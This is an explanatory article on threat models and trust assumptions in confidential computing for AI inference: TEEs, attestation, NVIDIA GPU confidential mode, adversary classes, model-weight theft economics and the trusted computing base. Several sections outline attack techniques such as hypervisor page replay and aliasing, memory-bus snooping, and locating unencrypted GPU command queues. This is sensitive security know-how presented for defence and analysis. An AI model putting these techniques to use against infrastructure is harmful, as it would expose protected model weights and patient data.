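# Threat models and trust assumptions of confidential computing for AI workloads

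## How a protected machine runs an AI model

Confidential computing is a way of running a program on someone else's computer so that the computer's owner cannot read or alter the data the program works on. Ordinary encryption protects data at rest (on a disk) and in transit (on a network), but not data in use, because a processor needs data in readable form, or plaintext, to compute with it. Whoever controls the processor can normally read its memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, defines the field in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

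A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated place to run code. The Consortium requires it to provide only "a level of assurance" of three properties: outsiders cannot see the data while the TEE works on it (data confidentiality), change that data (data integrity) or change the running code (code integrity). Outsiders can include other programs on the machine, its operating system, its administrators, its owner and anyone with physical access. The stated goal is to make an attack by the machine's owner uneconomic rather than impossible. Hiding the code is optional. The weights of an AI model, the billions of numbers that training produces, count as data, so the confidentiality requirement covers them.

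### Three parties and one server

Anthropic's paper on confidential inference distinguishes a model owner, a data owner and a service provider. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Suppose an AI company has trained a model that summarises medical records. The company owns the model's weights and does not want anyone to copy them. A hospital owns the records and must keep them private. The model runs on a server that the AI company rents from a cloud operator. The server has graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation.

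The operator of an ordinary server can read everything on it. A program called the hypervisor divides the physical machine into virtual machines (VMs) and gives each one a share of processor time and memory. The hypervisor, the host operating system and the boot firmware make up the host, which has higher privileges than any VM. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the prompt, the generated text, the weights and the KV cache (a store of intermediate results for the text processed so far) as plaintext within the host's reach. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes a commercial confidential service, says that without confidential computing the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". Customer data can leak even if the operator is not malicious. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's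 technology, mentions software bugs, rogue insiders and stray crash dumps as causes of leaks, which often leave no trace.

Under confidential computing, the hypervisor still decides which VM runs and how much memory it gets, but it can no longer read the VM's contents. An enclave is a TEE that holds all or part of one process, as in Intel SGX. A confidential VM is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, as in Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA. A confidential GPU runs in a mode that blocks the host from its memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and a confidential VM. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's version cannot work alone. A protected AI model therefore normally runs in a confidential VM and a confidential GPU together.

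A threat model states the assets to protect, the adversary's powers and the guarantees that should hold against that adversary. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* gives one for the Linux kernel inside a confidential VM. The assets are the kernel's private memory and its execution context. The adversary is a misbehaving host that controls nearly all communication between the kernel and the hardware. The host should not be able to read or alter the private memory and registers, or gain privileges inside the VM. The model does not guarantee that the VM keeps running, since the host can always withhold processor time or memory. For the hospital, the assets are the weights, the records and the answers, and the operator may switch the service off but should not learn what it computes.

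### Memory encryption, access control and attestation

Memory encryption protects data after it leaves the processor chip. AMD's server processors have an encryption engine in each memory controller, and every SEV-SNP virtual machine receives its own random key when it boots. Whatever the VM writes to its private memory leaves the chip as ciphertext, so a thief who removes a memory module can't read the data. Data stays in plaintext inside the chip, including in its caches. Intel (2026) calls memory encryption "by itself" insufficient for confidential computing, partly because the hypervisor runs on the same chip, on the plaintext side of the encryption engine.

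Access control closes that gap. The processor enforces it together with trusted firmware, the vendor-signed code that keeps VMs isolated. AMD keeps a table with a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, which records the page's owner. The hypervisor can assign a page to a VM with a special instruction, but any later attempt by the hypervisor to write to that page causes a fault. The entry also fixes the address at which the VM sees the page, so a hostile hypervisor cannot rearrange the VM's pages. Intel marks each cache line (64 bytes of memory) with an ownership bit. If software outside the protected mode reads a line that belongs to a confidential VM, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the firmware as a module that runs in a special processor mode between host and guest and manages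 their separation.

A hospital benefits from these two mechanisms only if it can tell that the operator has switched them on, and attestation provides the evidence. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE. A verifier sends a random challenge, and the hardware signs a report containing both the measurement and the challenge, so an old report cannot be reused. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value it expects. The operator only relays the messages. On AMD processors, the signing key is unique to the chip and depends on the firmware version, which stops outdated firmware with known bugs from passing as current. AMD issues a certificate that authenticates the key.

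### One request from start to finish

Before the hospital sends any data, the operator's hypervisor creates the confidential VM and hands its initial code and data, typically a firmware image, to AMD's security processor. This separate controller on the chip measures them by computing a hash. The operator can read the image, but changing it would produce a different hash. On an ordinary server, the operator could replace the model-serving software with a version that copies every record to a log, and neither customer would have a way to notice. The launch hash often covers only the first boot stage, so later stages need their own measurements. A virtual TPM, a software version of the chip that records how a PC boots, can take these measurements inside the VM. Reshetova and Bilbao treat the firmware, the kernel and even the kernel's command line as untrusted until attestation has established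 their integrity, because the host loaded them.

Next the VM must verify that it is connected to a real GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA's driver inside the VM and the firmware on the GPU use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. The GPU then attests itself. According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits, and the GPU returns it inside a signed report. The signature traces back to a private key that NVIDIA burned into the chip's fuses. NVIDIA destroys all other copies of this key during manufacture. The verifier checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the certificates and compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values for that driver and firmware. Programs may run on the GPU only after these checks pass.

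On an ordinary GPU, the operator's administrators can read memory and control registers directly from the host. In confidential mode, a firewall blocks this access. Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall on an H100 by reading the whole 16-megabyte register window as an attacker would. They found that 99.78 per cent of the fields returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers found no public documentation of what those registers do.

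At this point the model weights are still encrypted in storage, and a key-release service holds the model key. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the service checks the attestation evidence and releases the model key into the VM, which then decrypts the weights. To protect the model key in transit, the VM can generate a key pair and place a hash of the public key in its attestation report, so that the service can encrypt the model key for the VM it has checked. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor could read the model key from memory, so encrypting the disk would do little to protect the AI company's weights from the operator. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the supplier of the confidential-computing software should not hold production model keys unless it explicitly runs a trusted release service.

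The hospital also verifies the TEE before it sends a record. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls this mutual attestation, in which the model provider verifies the TEE before releasing the key and the user verifies it before sending data. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a working chat client that requests evidence from both the CPU and the GPU and compares the VM's hash with a published value before it encrypts the prompt. The prompt is then decrypted inside the TEE. An ordinary hosted service also encrypts its connections, but the host can read the records as soon as the server decrypts them. With a TEE, the operator should see only ciphertext. Whether the AI company can read the records depends on the code in the VM, since a program that logs prompts can still have a valid measurement. The hospital therefore has to know what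 code the hash represents.

Weights and records must then reach the GPU over PCIe, the link that connects it to the CPU. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts the ciphertext in a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can also read. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into its protected region. Each message carries an authentication tag, so altered data fails the check. Both ends also count the messages, so a message sent a second time fails because the count no longer matches. On an ordinary server, the host or a technician with a bus analyser could copy the traffic, and earlier researchers reconstructed deep-learning models by snooping on memory and PCIe buses. Gu and colleagues found that the contents of driver commands are encrypted in transit, but most of the bookkeeping data around them stays readable.

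*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes an alternative to the bounce buffer for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Hardware at both ends encrypts the link, and the GPU can access the VM's memory directly once the VM has accepted the GPU. This requires a compatible CPU.

The GPU computes the summary on plaintext, encrypts the result and sends it back the same way. The VM decrypts it and encrypts it again for the hospital. The host forwards this ciphertext, whereas an ordinary host could have read the answer in the VM's memory. The next request skips most of these steps because attestation is typically a one-time event at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. When the operator resets the GPU for another customer, the session keys disappear and the firmware scrubs the memory.

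### Where the data is readable

| Place | Who could read it on an ordinary server | State in the protected system |
|---|---|---|
| CPU cores and caches | Host software | Plaintext, with access control against the host |
| Main memory | Host software, or someone probing the memory | Ciphertext under the VM's key |
| Bounce buffer and PCIe link | Host software, or someone with a bus analyser | Ciphertext under a session key |
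| GPU cores and on-package memory | Host software, through PCIe | Plaintext on the H100, behind a firewall |
| NVLink, the direct link between GPUs | Someone probing the link | Plaintext on Hopper, ciphertext on Blackwell |

Accounts differ on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that HBM is unprotected on the H100 and that the Blackwell B100 introduces encryption for it. Asad and Grunseid also write that data stays encrypted in GPU memory on the B200, but their list of encrypted boundaries includes only PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur, writing for NVIDIA, describe NVLink encryption on Blackwell but mention none for HBM. It is safer to assume that weights and records sit in HBM as plaintext on both Hopper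 and Blackwell data-centre GPUs. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell instead has memory chips outside the package, and NVIDIA's release notes state that the traffic to them is encrypted.

Large models need several GPUs, so it matters whether the NVLink traffic between them is encrypted. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves this traffic unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it for up to eight GPUs in one confidential VM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as having a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

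Computing on plaintext also keeps the slowdown small, because the GPU's arithmetic runs at normal speed and delays occur only when data or commands cross an encrypted boundary. Asad and Grunseid measured inference throughput losses of about 1 to 3 per cent on B200 GPUs with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 per cent with stock software. In its own test of a 397-billion-parameter model on the newer B300, NVIDIA measured losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the load and prompt length.

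## The adversaries hardware isolation is meant to stop

The weights and records are plaintext inside the processors, so their safety depends on who can get close to that plaintext and with what tools. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, lists four classes of attacker: a tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, a physical attacker, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. The administrator and physical attacker classes are worth dividing further, because an intruder in the hypervisor has less to work with than an employee with valid credentials, and a technician with ten minutes in the server room can do less than a laboratory with months to work.

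### What each attacker can do

A tenant rents a virtual machine (VM) on the same physical server as the AI company and can run any code in it, but has no rights over the host. *Cascade* (2026), a study of attacks on AI systems built from several components, describes this attacker getting a program onto the target's hardware and exploiting what the two programs share. Shared caches leak timing information, and Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. ANSSI expects ordinary VMs to protect against a tenant and recommends confidential VMs as a second layer. A tenant who breaks out of the VM may gain an administrator's powers.

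An attacker who has compromised the hypervisor can read and write all ordinary memory, choose which physical pages hold a VM's memory, interrupt the VM at chosen moments, feed it false data from devices, and shut it down. A malicious administrator can do the same with valid credentials, and can also change a workload before it starts. In the threat model of *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI in protected CPUs and GPUs, an administrator of Kubernetes (software that distributes programs over a cluster of machines) can also enter a confidential VM with a remote command. Memory encryption does not protect against this, because the command runs inside the VM, where the data is unencrypted.

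The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes the malicious infrastructure operator as the primary adversary for confidential computing. ANSSI likewise considers protection against an untrusted hypervisor the technology's core benefit, and finds no other hardware-based protection on the market. It adds the conditions that attestation must cover all the code, the manufacturer's as well as the user's, and that the software in the VM must withstand attacks from the host that it would never face on an ordinary machine.

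A person with brief physical access can pull out a memory module and read it elsewhere (a cold-boot attack), or plug a device into a free port. A more capable attacker can attach a device to the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, while the machine is running. A well-equipped laboratory can go further and open the chip, scrape away its layers and probe the circuits with an electron microscope. ANSSI puts all these attackers in one class, whose members can read and write physical memory without restriction and alter the traffic on any bus.

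The last class is anyone who can obtain the private keys that manufacturers place in their chips. An employee could copy them, a spy could infiltrate a supplier, or a state could compel the company to cooperate. The attacker would not need to break into the AI company's server, because they could use a valid key to sign an attestation report for an unprotected machine, and the hospital's client would accept it. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a draft from a US non-profit research organisation, adds a related case, in which someone coerces the cloud provider or chip maker that runs the evidence-checking service into approving a bad machine. Customers can avoid that risk by checking the hardware's signature themselves, but this does not help if the manufacturer's keys have leaked.

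### Where ANSSI and the Consortium differ

The Confidential Computing Consortium sorts threats by method instead of by attacker. Its scope includes software attacks from anywhere on the host, attacks on the protocols for attestation and for moving workloads and data, cryptographic attacks, "basic" physical attacks, and crude tampering in the supply chain, such as adding a debugging port. It excludes long or invasive physical attacks, attacks on the manufacture of the processor or its keys, and attempts to take the service down.

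The two schemes agree about tenants and administrators but not about hardware attacks. The Consortium counts removing memory modules and monitoring a bus as basic attacks, which puts them in scope. ANSSI writes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks. AMD (2020) takes a position between the two in its white paper on SEV-SNP, where it says that encryption can defeat the analysis of removed memory chips but that manipulating the memory bus of a running machine is out of scope. The Consortium warns that vendors differ on which attacks they cover, especially integrity, rollback and replay attacks. Its newer *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the technology does not cover all physical attacks and depends partly on the data centre's own security. The hospital should go by the chip maker's threat model, because the Consortium's list doesn't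 commit any particular vendor.

The threat models also differ in smaller ways. ANSSI excludes the manufacturer and its whole supply chain as a single adversary, whereas the Consortium keeps gross tampering in scope. The Consortium's list also includes cryptographic attacks, but MITRE assumes that nobody can break AES-256 encryption or forge the hardware's signatures.

If physical attacks are out of scope, customers have to trust whoever controls physical access to the machines. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for confidential computing on Kubernetes clusters, is unusually open about this. It trusts the cloud company as the host of the machines but not as the operator of the hypervisor, although the same company usually fills both roles. This makes sense if the likely attacker is an intruder or a rogue employee working remotely, and the company is honest enough to guard its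 own server rooms, but much less sense if the company itself is the adversary.

The hospital also cannot check the physical half of this arrangement remotely. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that users of confidential VMs rely on a trusted host, but attestation does not identify that host. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes the problem to TEE makers' decision to give up resistance to physical attacks in return for very low overhead. On this view, Microsoft's and Google's confidential computing products are joint products of a chip maker and a cloud operator.

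### From a benign hypervisor to a hostile one

AMD changed its assumed adversary between generations, and the design had to change with it. SEV, from 2016, encrypts each VM's memory under its own key. SEV-ES, from 2017, also encrypts the processor's registers whenever control passes from the VM to the hypervisor. AMD built both for a hypervisor that is "benign but vulnerable", meaning that it may have exploitable bugs but isn't trying to harm the VMs. Keeping data secret provides much of the protection needed under that assumption, since the main worry is a bug that exposes memory to the wrong reader. But if an intruder uses such a bug to take over the hypervisor completely, the hypervisor is no longer benign, and the older model doesn't cover that case well.

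SEV-SNP no longer assumes good intent. The hypervisor, the host's firmware, its device drivers and the other VMs may all be malicious, and they may work together. Encryption alone does not stop a malicious hypervisor from writing to a VM's memory, so it can do damage without reading anything. Suppose the hospital revokes a former employee's access, and the VM updates the list of permitted users in its memory. The hypervisor can't read the list, but it can copy that page's ciphertext before the change and restore it afterwards. The old ciphertext is at its original address and under the right key, so it decrypts correctly and the former employee has access again. This is a replay attack, and it works better if the attacker knows what the old data was.

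Under plain encryption, the hypervisor can also overwrite a page with junk, which the VM then decrypts to random values. It can tamper with the mapping between the VM's addresses and physical memory as well. In an aliasing attack, the hypervisor maps two of the VM's pages to one physical page, so a write to one corrupts the other. In a re-mapping attack, it switches one of the VM's pages between several physical pages, so the VM finds only some of the data it wrote.

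These attacks do harm without breaking the encryption, by making software in the VM act on the wrong data. AMD concedes that the software's behaviour is then hard to predict, since programs generally cannot detect that their memory has changed. SEV-SNP therefore adds the rule that a VM reading a private page must get either the value it last wrote there or an error. The rule should hold even if the hypervisor has moved the page to disk or the whole VM to another server.

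AMD's table of page owners prevents replay, corruption and aliasing by blocking the hypervisor's writes and fixing each page's address. Preventing re-mapping also requires the VM's cooperation. Each entry in the table has a "validated" bit, which the hardware clears when the hypervisor assigns the page and which only the VM can set. If the hypervisor maps a new page to an address that the VM has already validated, the VM gets an exception instead of false contents. These protections cover attacks by software, but a person who manipulates the memory from outside the processor can bypass the table.

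### A bar set by cost

The Consortium aims to ensure that an attack by the machine's owner during execution is not "economically or logically viable." It acknowledges that nation states and some academic institutions weigh the costs differently.

The economic half of this goal is to make attacks uneconomic by keeping *pV* < *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the prize to the attacker, and *C* is the full cost of the attack, including equipment, staff and the risk of punishment. *V* may be modest for one hospital's records, but it is much higher for model weights. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that weights represent billions of dollars in training investment. If a set of weights is worth $1 billion to a thief and the theft costs $10 million in total, the attempt pays once the chance of success exceeds 1 per cent.

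Equipment need not add much to that cost. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* reports that the TEE.Fail attack extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems using a $1,000 device on the memory bus. For attacks of this kind, most of *C* comes from the difficulty of reaching the server unnoticed and from what a cloud operator stands to lose if its customers find out.

The value of stolen weights also grows over time. VentureBeat cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the cost of training frontier models has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If the value to a thief, *V*, rose at the same rate, it would be about 14 times as high after three years, and the break-even chance in the example would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.07 per cent, even if the hardware stayed the same. Training cost is only a rough stand-in for *V*. Thieves can't sell stolen weights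 as openly as the owner can, and a model loses value when better ones appear. But a state may want the weights for military or intelligence reasons and not care whether the theft is profitable.

An alternative is to name the attacker first and then ask what would stop them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, matches five levels of attacker to five security levels. The top attacker has state-level infrastructure and can spend up to $1 billion on one operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn the highest security level, SL5, into a standard for AI data centres. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scheme to research know-how and leaves each organisation to decide which attacker is worth the expense of defending against.

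Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains what RAND's top two levels mean for an AI service. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, but asks for a TEE protected against physical attacks. A processor whose maker excludes live attacks on the memory bus from its threat model does not meet that condition by itself. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* instead proposes purpose-built sites with restricted physical access and one-way data links.

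### Insiders at the operator and at the AI company

Cohere lists privileged insiders at the cloud provider and at Cohere itself among the adversaries its service should stop. Isolation applies equally to both groups as long as they only try to read protected memory. However, the cloud provider's engineers work outside the TEE, while engineers at the AI company may help decide what runs inside it.

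Anyone allowed to add to the key-release service's list of approved measurements can approve a version of the program that copies the weights out, and attestation will then correctly confirm that an approved program is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that whoever can edit the release policy can technically decrypt the weights. In their example, an intruder takes over the AI company's administrator account at the cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, and edits the policy to grant themselves access, all without attacking a TEE. Someone who controls the build environment can also slip malicious code into the program before anyone measures it.

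Stricter use of the technology narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The Confidential Computing Consortium now describes three levels of adoption. At the first, a company just switches on confidential VMs. At the second, it releases keys only after attestation, but the measurement covers the VM image and not the applications, and administrators can often still log in. The Consortium claims less exposure to an organisation's own administrators only at the third level, where the measurement extends to the application and the VM permits no interactive logins. These controls restrain the people who operate the VM, but not those who approve its next version.

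To partly counter an insider who plants malware in the operating system, MITRE's draft lets the software vendor's reference values override the customer's own list of approved code. For the application itself, MITRE accepts the customer's policy as the source of truth, so an insider who controls that policy remains a problem. Asad and colleagues similarly distrust the workload provider's own operators but trust the measured code, which means someone must still decide which code to trust.

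The distinction between the two kinds of insider disappears if the AI company stores its model key in the cloud operator's key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the operator could then bypass the release policy and decrypt the weights. To prevent this, the AI company can run its own key service or place one inside the TEE. RAND's top two security levels effectively require a key service inside the TEE.

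### Intended protection for the weights and records

The table applies these distinctions to the AI company's rented server. It gives the aims of the design, which published attacks have sometimes defeated.

| Adversary | Relevant powers | Intended protection |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Runs code on the same server and observes shared hardware | Yes, on top of ordinary VM isolation, but only partial against side channels |
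| Intruder in the hypervisor | Controls memory mapping, interrupts and devices | Yes, against reading or altering private memory, but not against a shutdown |
| Operator's administrator | Has the same powers, plus valid credentials and access to the VM image before launch | Yes, if the customers check attestation and the VM gives administrators no way in |
| Person with brief physical access | Removes memory modules or plugs in a device | Yes, for data in removed main memory, but AMD excludes live manipulation of the memory bus |
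| Well-equipped laboratory | Opens and probes the chip over a long period | None |
| Manufacturer, or a state that can compel it | Obtains signing keys or alters the chip | None |
| AI company's administrator, with no say over code or keys | Operates the VM from outside | Yes, if attestation covers the application and the VM permits no logins |
| AI company's insider who approves code or edits the release policy | Decides which program receives the model key | None |

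## What must still be trusted, and how large it is

The chip maker and the people who approve the AI company's code can defeat the protection because the design relies on them. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that the design relies on in the same way, so a failure in any of it could break the guarantee.

A component is trusted here if it can break the guarantee, even if customers lack the good reason to believe it won't that would make it trustworthy. Every TDX customer, for example, has to trust Intel's TDX module, the firmware that separates confidential VMs from the hypervisor. Yet *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let a hypervisor take over a VM completely.

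Customers can check some components better than others. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a review of confidential VMs in public clouds, distinguishes components that nobody measures, those that the hardware measures but whose source is closed, and those whose measurement a customer can reproduce from source. A matching hash shows that a closed-source component has not changed, but not what it does. Reproducible components also stay in the TCB, because a bug in verified code can still leak data.

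*They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software, defines the TCB in the usual way, as the processor, the TEE's firmware and the code the user loads. ANSSI calls the first two the manufacturer's TCB and the last the user-provided TCB, but warns that cloud providers often add their own code to the user's part. The provider is the adversary in this design, so it is better to count its code separately.

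### The manufacturer's part

Suppose the AI company's rented server has an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) lists what a customer must trust on the Intel side, including the processor with its virtualisation and memory-encryption features, the TDX module, the loaders that verify and start the module, the SGX enclaves that sign attestation reports, and Intel's online certification service. Swidowski and colleagues at Google add MCHECK, a routine that runs as part of a microcode update and checks the platform's configuration. They describe it as undocumented, closed source and complex, and they could not review it despite Intel's cooperation.

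Intel publishes the source code of the TDX module and its loaders. A customer who reads it must still trust that Intel built the signed binary from that code, as Cheng and colleagues point out. Rebuilding the binary and comparing hashes would show whether it did. The security company CENSUS did this for the enclave that signs TDX reports, and the hashes matched. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) found no equivalent procedure for the TDX module. Intel's *TDX Module* repository has build instructions that should produce an identical binary, so either CENSUS missed them or Intel added them later.

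Signing keys are harder to check. According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key. CENSUS considers it unlikely that Intel would sign a false report, but no customer could detect one from the signatures. AMD offers a signing key unique to each chip and another derived from a seed that AMD's key server holds for each cloud provider.

A customer can also accidentally add to the TCB by accepting the verdict of Intel's evidence-checking service without comparing it with the original evidence. During its tests, CENSUS found a non-malicious bug that showed this risk was real.

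### NVIDIA's confidential mode, studied from outside

NVIDIA has released the source of its kernel driver, but the GPU's firmware is closed. In a paper for the MLSys 2026 conference, Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University tried to reconstruct the system from outside. On a server with AMD processors and H100 GPUs, they assigned one GPU to a confidential VM, added logging code to NVIDIA's open drivers, and substituted a modified encryption library that recorded calls from NVIDIA's closed software. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and public talks.

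The confidential mode depends on several engines inside the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the signatures on later firmware. The GPU System Processor manages the GPU and establishes the session secret with the driver. A controller called SEC2 decrypts and verifies incoming data and erases memory. Copy engines move data in and out of the protected region and encrypt or decrypt it on the way. It is unclear which engine handles attestation, because an NVIDIA talk assigns it to the Foundation Security Processor and NVIDIA's patents assign it to SEC2. The researchers see no security difference, because customers must trust both engines.

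*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier paper by Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), notes that the firewall is the only protection for the plaintext in the GPU's on-package memory. The researchers ran their register scan, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode both off and on. With it off, 7.94 per cent of the fields returned values and 80.25 per cent returned error codes. Confidential mode cut the readable fields to 1,042, and nearly all the rest returned zero.

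Blocked registers and empty addresses both return zero, which makes an attacker's work harder but also prevents the scan from distinguishing them. The 1,042 readable fields may be ones that the host needs to manage the card, and the researchers called on NVIDIA to explain them. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show which ones the host could change.

They also traced six paths by which data moves between the VM and the GPU.

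| Data path | Protection observed | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands from the driver to the GPU System Processor | Encrypted contents | Addresses, headers and queue pointers |
| Memory transfers through the same processor | Encrypted contents | Timing that varies with size |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | Encrypted contents | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
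| Management of memory shared by CPU and GPU | Encryption or protected memory for most structures | Queue pointers and completion signals of the set-up channel |
| Memory erasure | Signed commands | Readable commands, and completion signals open to tampering |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on the GPU | Unknown | Unknown |

The host can learn about GPU commands from the command channel's unencrypted bookkeeping. The driver and the GPU exchange commands through queues in memory that the host can read. A table in the same memory lists the addresses of the queues, and its first entry is its own address. An attacker can therefore find the table by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address, then use it to locate every queue. The queue pointers show which message is active, and the length in a message's header can identify the type of command. The host can also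 move the pointers, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, but authentication tags stop the host from forging them.

The weak points in memory erasure have a different cause. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it has no protected way to signal to the driver that it has finished. The researchers could not explain this design choice. They recommend encrypting the bookkeeping data as well as the commands. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

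None of these leaks exposed weights or prompts. But weights and records travel through CUDA, whose runtime and user-mode driver are closed-source. The researchers saw CUDA fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, which is consistent with encrypted transfers, but they could not follow the data and marked both confidentiality and integrity as unknown. The hospital therefore has the least outside evidence about the path that matters most to it. The study also did not test several GPUs working together, or the newer method that gives a GPU direct access to the VM's memory.

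### The user's part

The user's part is everything the AI company chooses to run inside the confidential VM. In the example, this is the Linux kernel, NVIDIA's drivers, CUDA, the inference server (the program that loads the weights and answers requests) and the model's own code. *Confidential LLM Inference* contrasts TDX, where customers must trust the whole guest operating system and its services, with SGX, where a minimal library can replace the operating system. Code with kernel privileges can read everything in the VM, so a flaw in an unrelated driver can expose the records.

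The GPU's protection also depends on the VM. Gu and colleagues point out that the VM has full power to configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes over the VM defeats that protection. GPU attestation provides signed measurements of the GPU's firmware but cannot verify the driver that loaded it, and CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange. The customer therefore has to verify the driver from the CPU side, for example by checking the VM's disk against known hashes.

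The name "user's part" is slightly misleading, because the hospital is a user but chose none of this software, and the AI company that chose it wrote only some of it. NVIDIA supplies code to both the manufacturer's part and the user's part. The AI company's choice is also limited. When CENSUS installed a newer NVIDIA driver than the deployment guide specified, the VM's kernel crashed.

### The part the cloud provider inserts

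Cloud providers commonly supply the firmware that boots the VM and the virtual TPM that records later boot stages. Some also add a paravisor, a privileged layer inside the VM that runs beneath the guest operating system and handles its interactions with the hardware. All of this code runs on the protected side of the boundary, so it can break the guarantee.

Eisoldt and colleagues found different gaps at Microsoft and Amazon. On Microsoft's Azure, the paravisor and the VM firmware were closed source. The hardware measured the firmware, but customers could not rebuild the firmware to learn what code the hash represented. The virtual TPM ran inside the paravisor. Customers received a copy of the hardware report that the paravisor had requested at boot, and could not put a new random challenge into it. Microsoft was developing an open-source paravisor but had not yet deployed it in these services.

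Amazon's VM firmware was open source, and customers could reproduce its hash and request fresh reports directly from the hardware. But the hash covered only that firmware. Before launch, a closed Amazon tool modified the customer's disk image, and the customer could not export the result to inspect it. Amazon also offered a virtual TPM, but it ran outside the VM under the hypervisor's control. A customer could therefore verify the firmware but not the operating system that would handle the records, and without a verified operating system, they could not rely on the check on the NVIDIA driver either.

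On Google Cloud, CENSUS could predict the measurement of its own kernel exactly. Google supplied a tool for checking the VM firmware's measurement but did not supply the firmware's source code.

These findings date from early 2025, and the providers may have changed their services since. In October 2025, ANSSI still judged that customers could not attest every boot step of a confidential VM with the cloud offerings then available. It said they could already do so on bare-metal servers, where they control the whole software stack, but only with expert engineering.

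A closed component may be harmless, and measuring it still helps. If the hospital's client accepts only the hash of a firmware release that the provider has published, a rogue administrator cannot substitute another version undetected. But the provider itself can still put anything it likes into the official release. This matters particularly for health data. Gematik, which certifies digital health services in Germany, requires "provider exclusion" for uses such as electronic patient records, meaning that the infrastructure provider must be technically unable to reach the cryptographic keys. Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that the cloud services they examined do not meet the assumption behind such rules.

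Using ordinary cloud services can add much more of the provider's systems to the trusted computing base (TCB). If the VM sends patient data to the provider's database or runs the provider's monitoring agent, ANSSI considers the provider's entire environment part of the TCB.

### An itemised count

No outsider can calculate the total size of these components, because several are closed. The table compares the public measures of size for the example with those for an ordinary VM on the same kind of server and a small SGX enclave. A dash means the component is absent.

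| Component | Public measure of size | Ordinary VM with GPU | Confidential VM with GPU | Small SGX enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor and microcode | Closed | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| TDX module | More than 34,862 lines | – | Trusted | – |
| TDX loaders | 4.5 MB source download | – | Trusted | – |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Tens of millions of lines in the full source tree, if the host runs Linux | Trusted | Not trusted | Not trusted |
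| Provider's VM firmware, virtual TPM or paravisor | Often closed | Trusted | Trusted | – |
| Guest Linux kernel | Tens of millions of lines in the full source tree | Trusted | Trusted | – |
| GPU firmware and CUDA | Closed | Trusted | Trusted | – |
| Inference server and model code | Depends on the AI company | Trusted | Trusted | Only code placed in the enclave |

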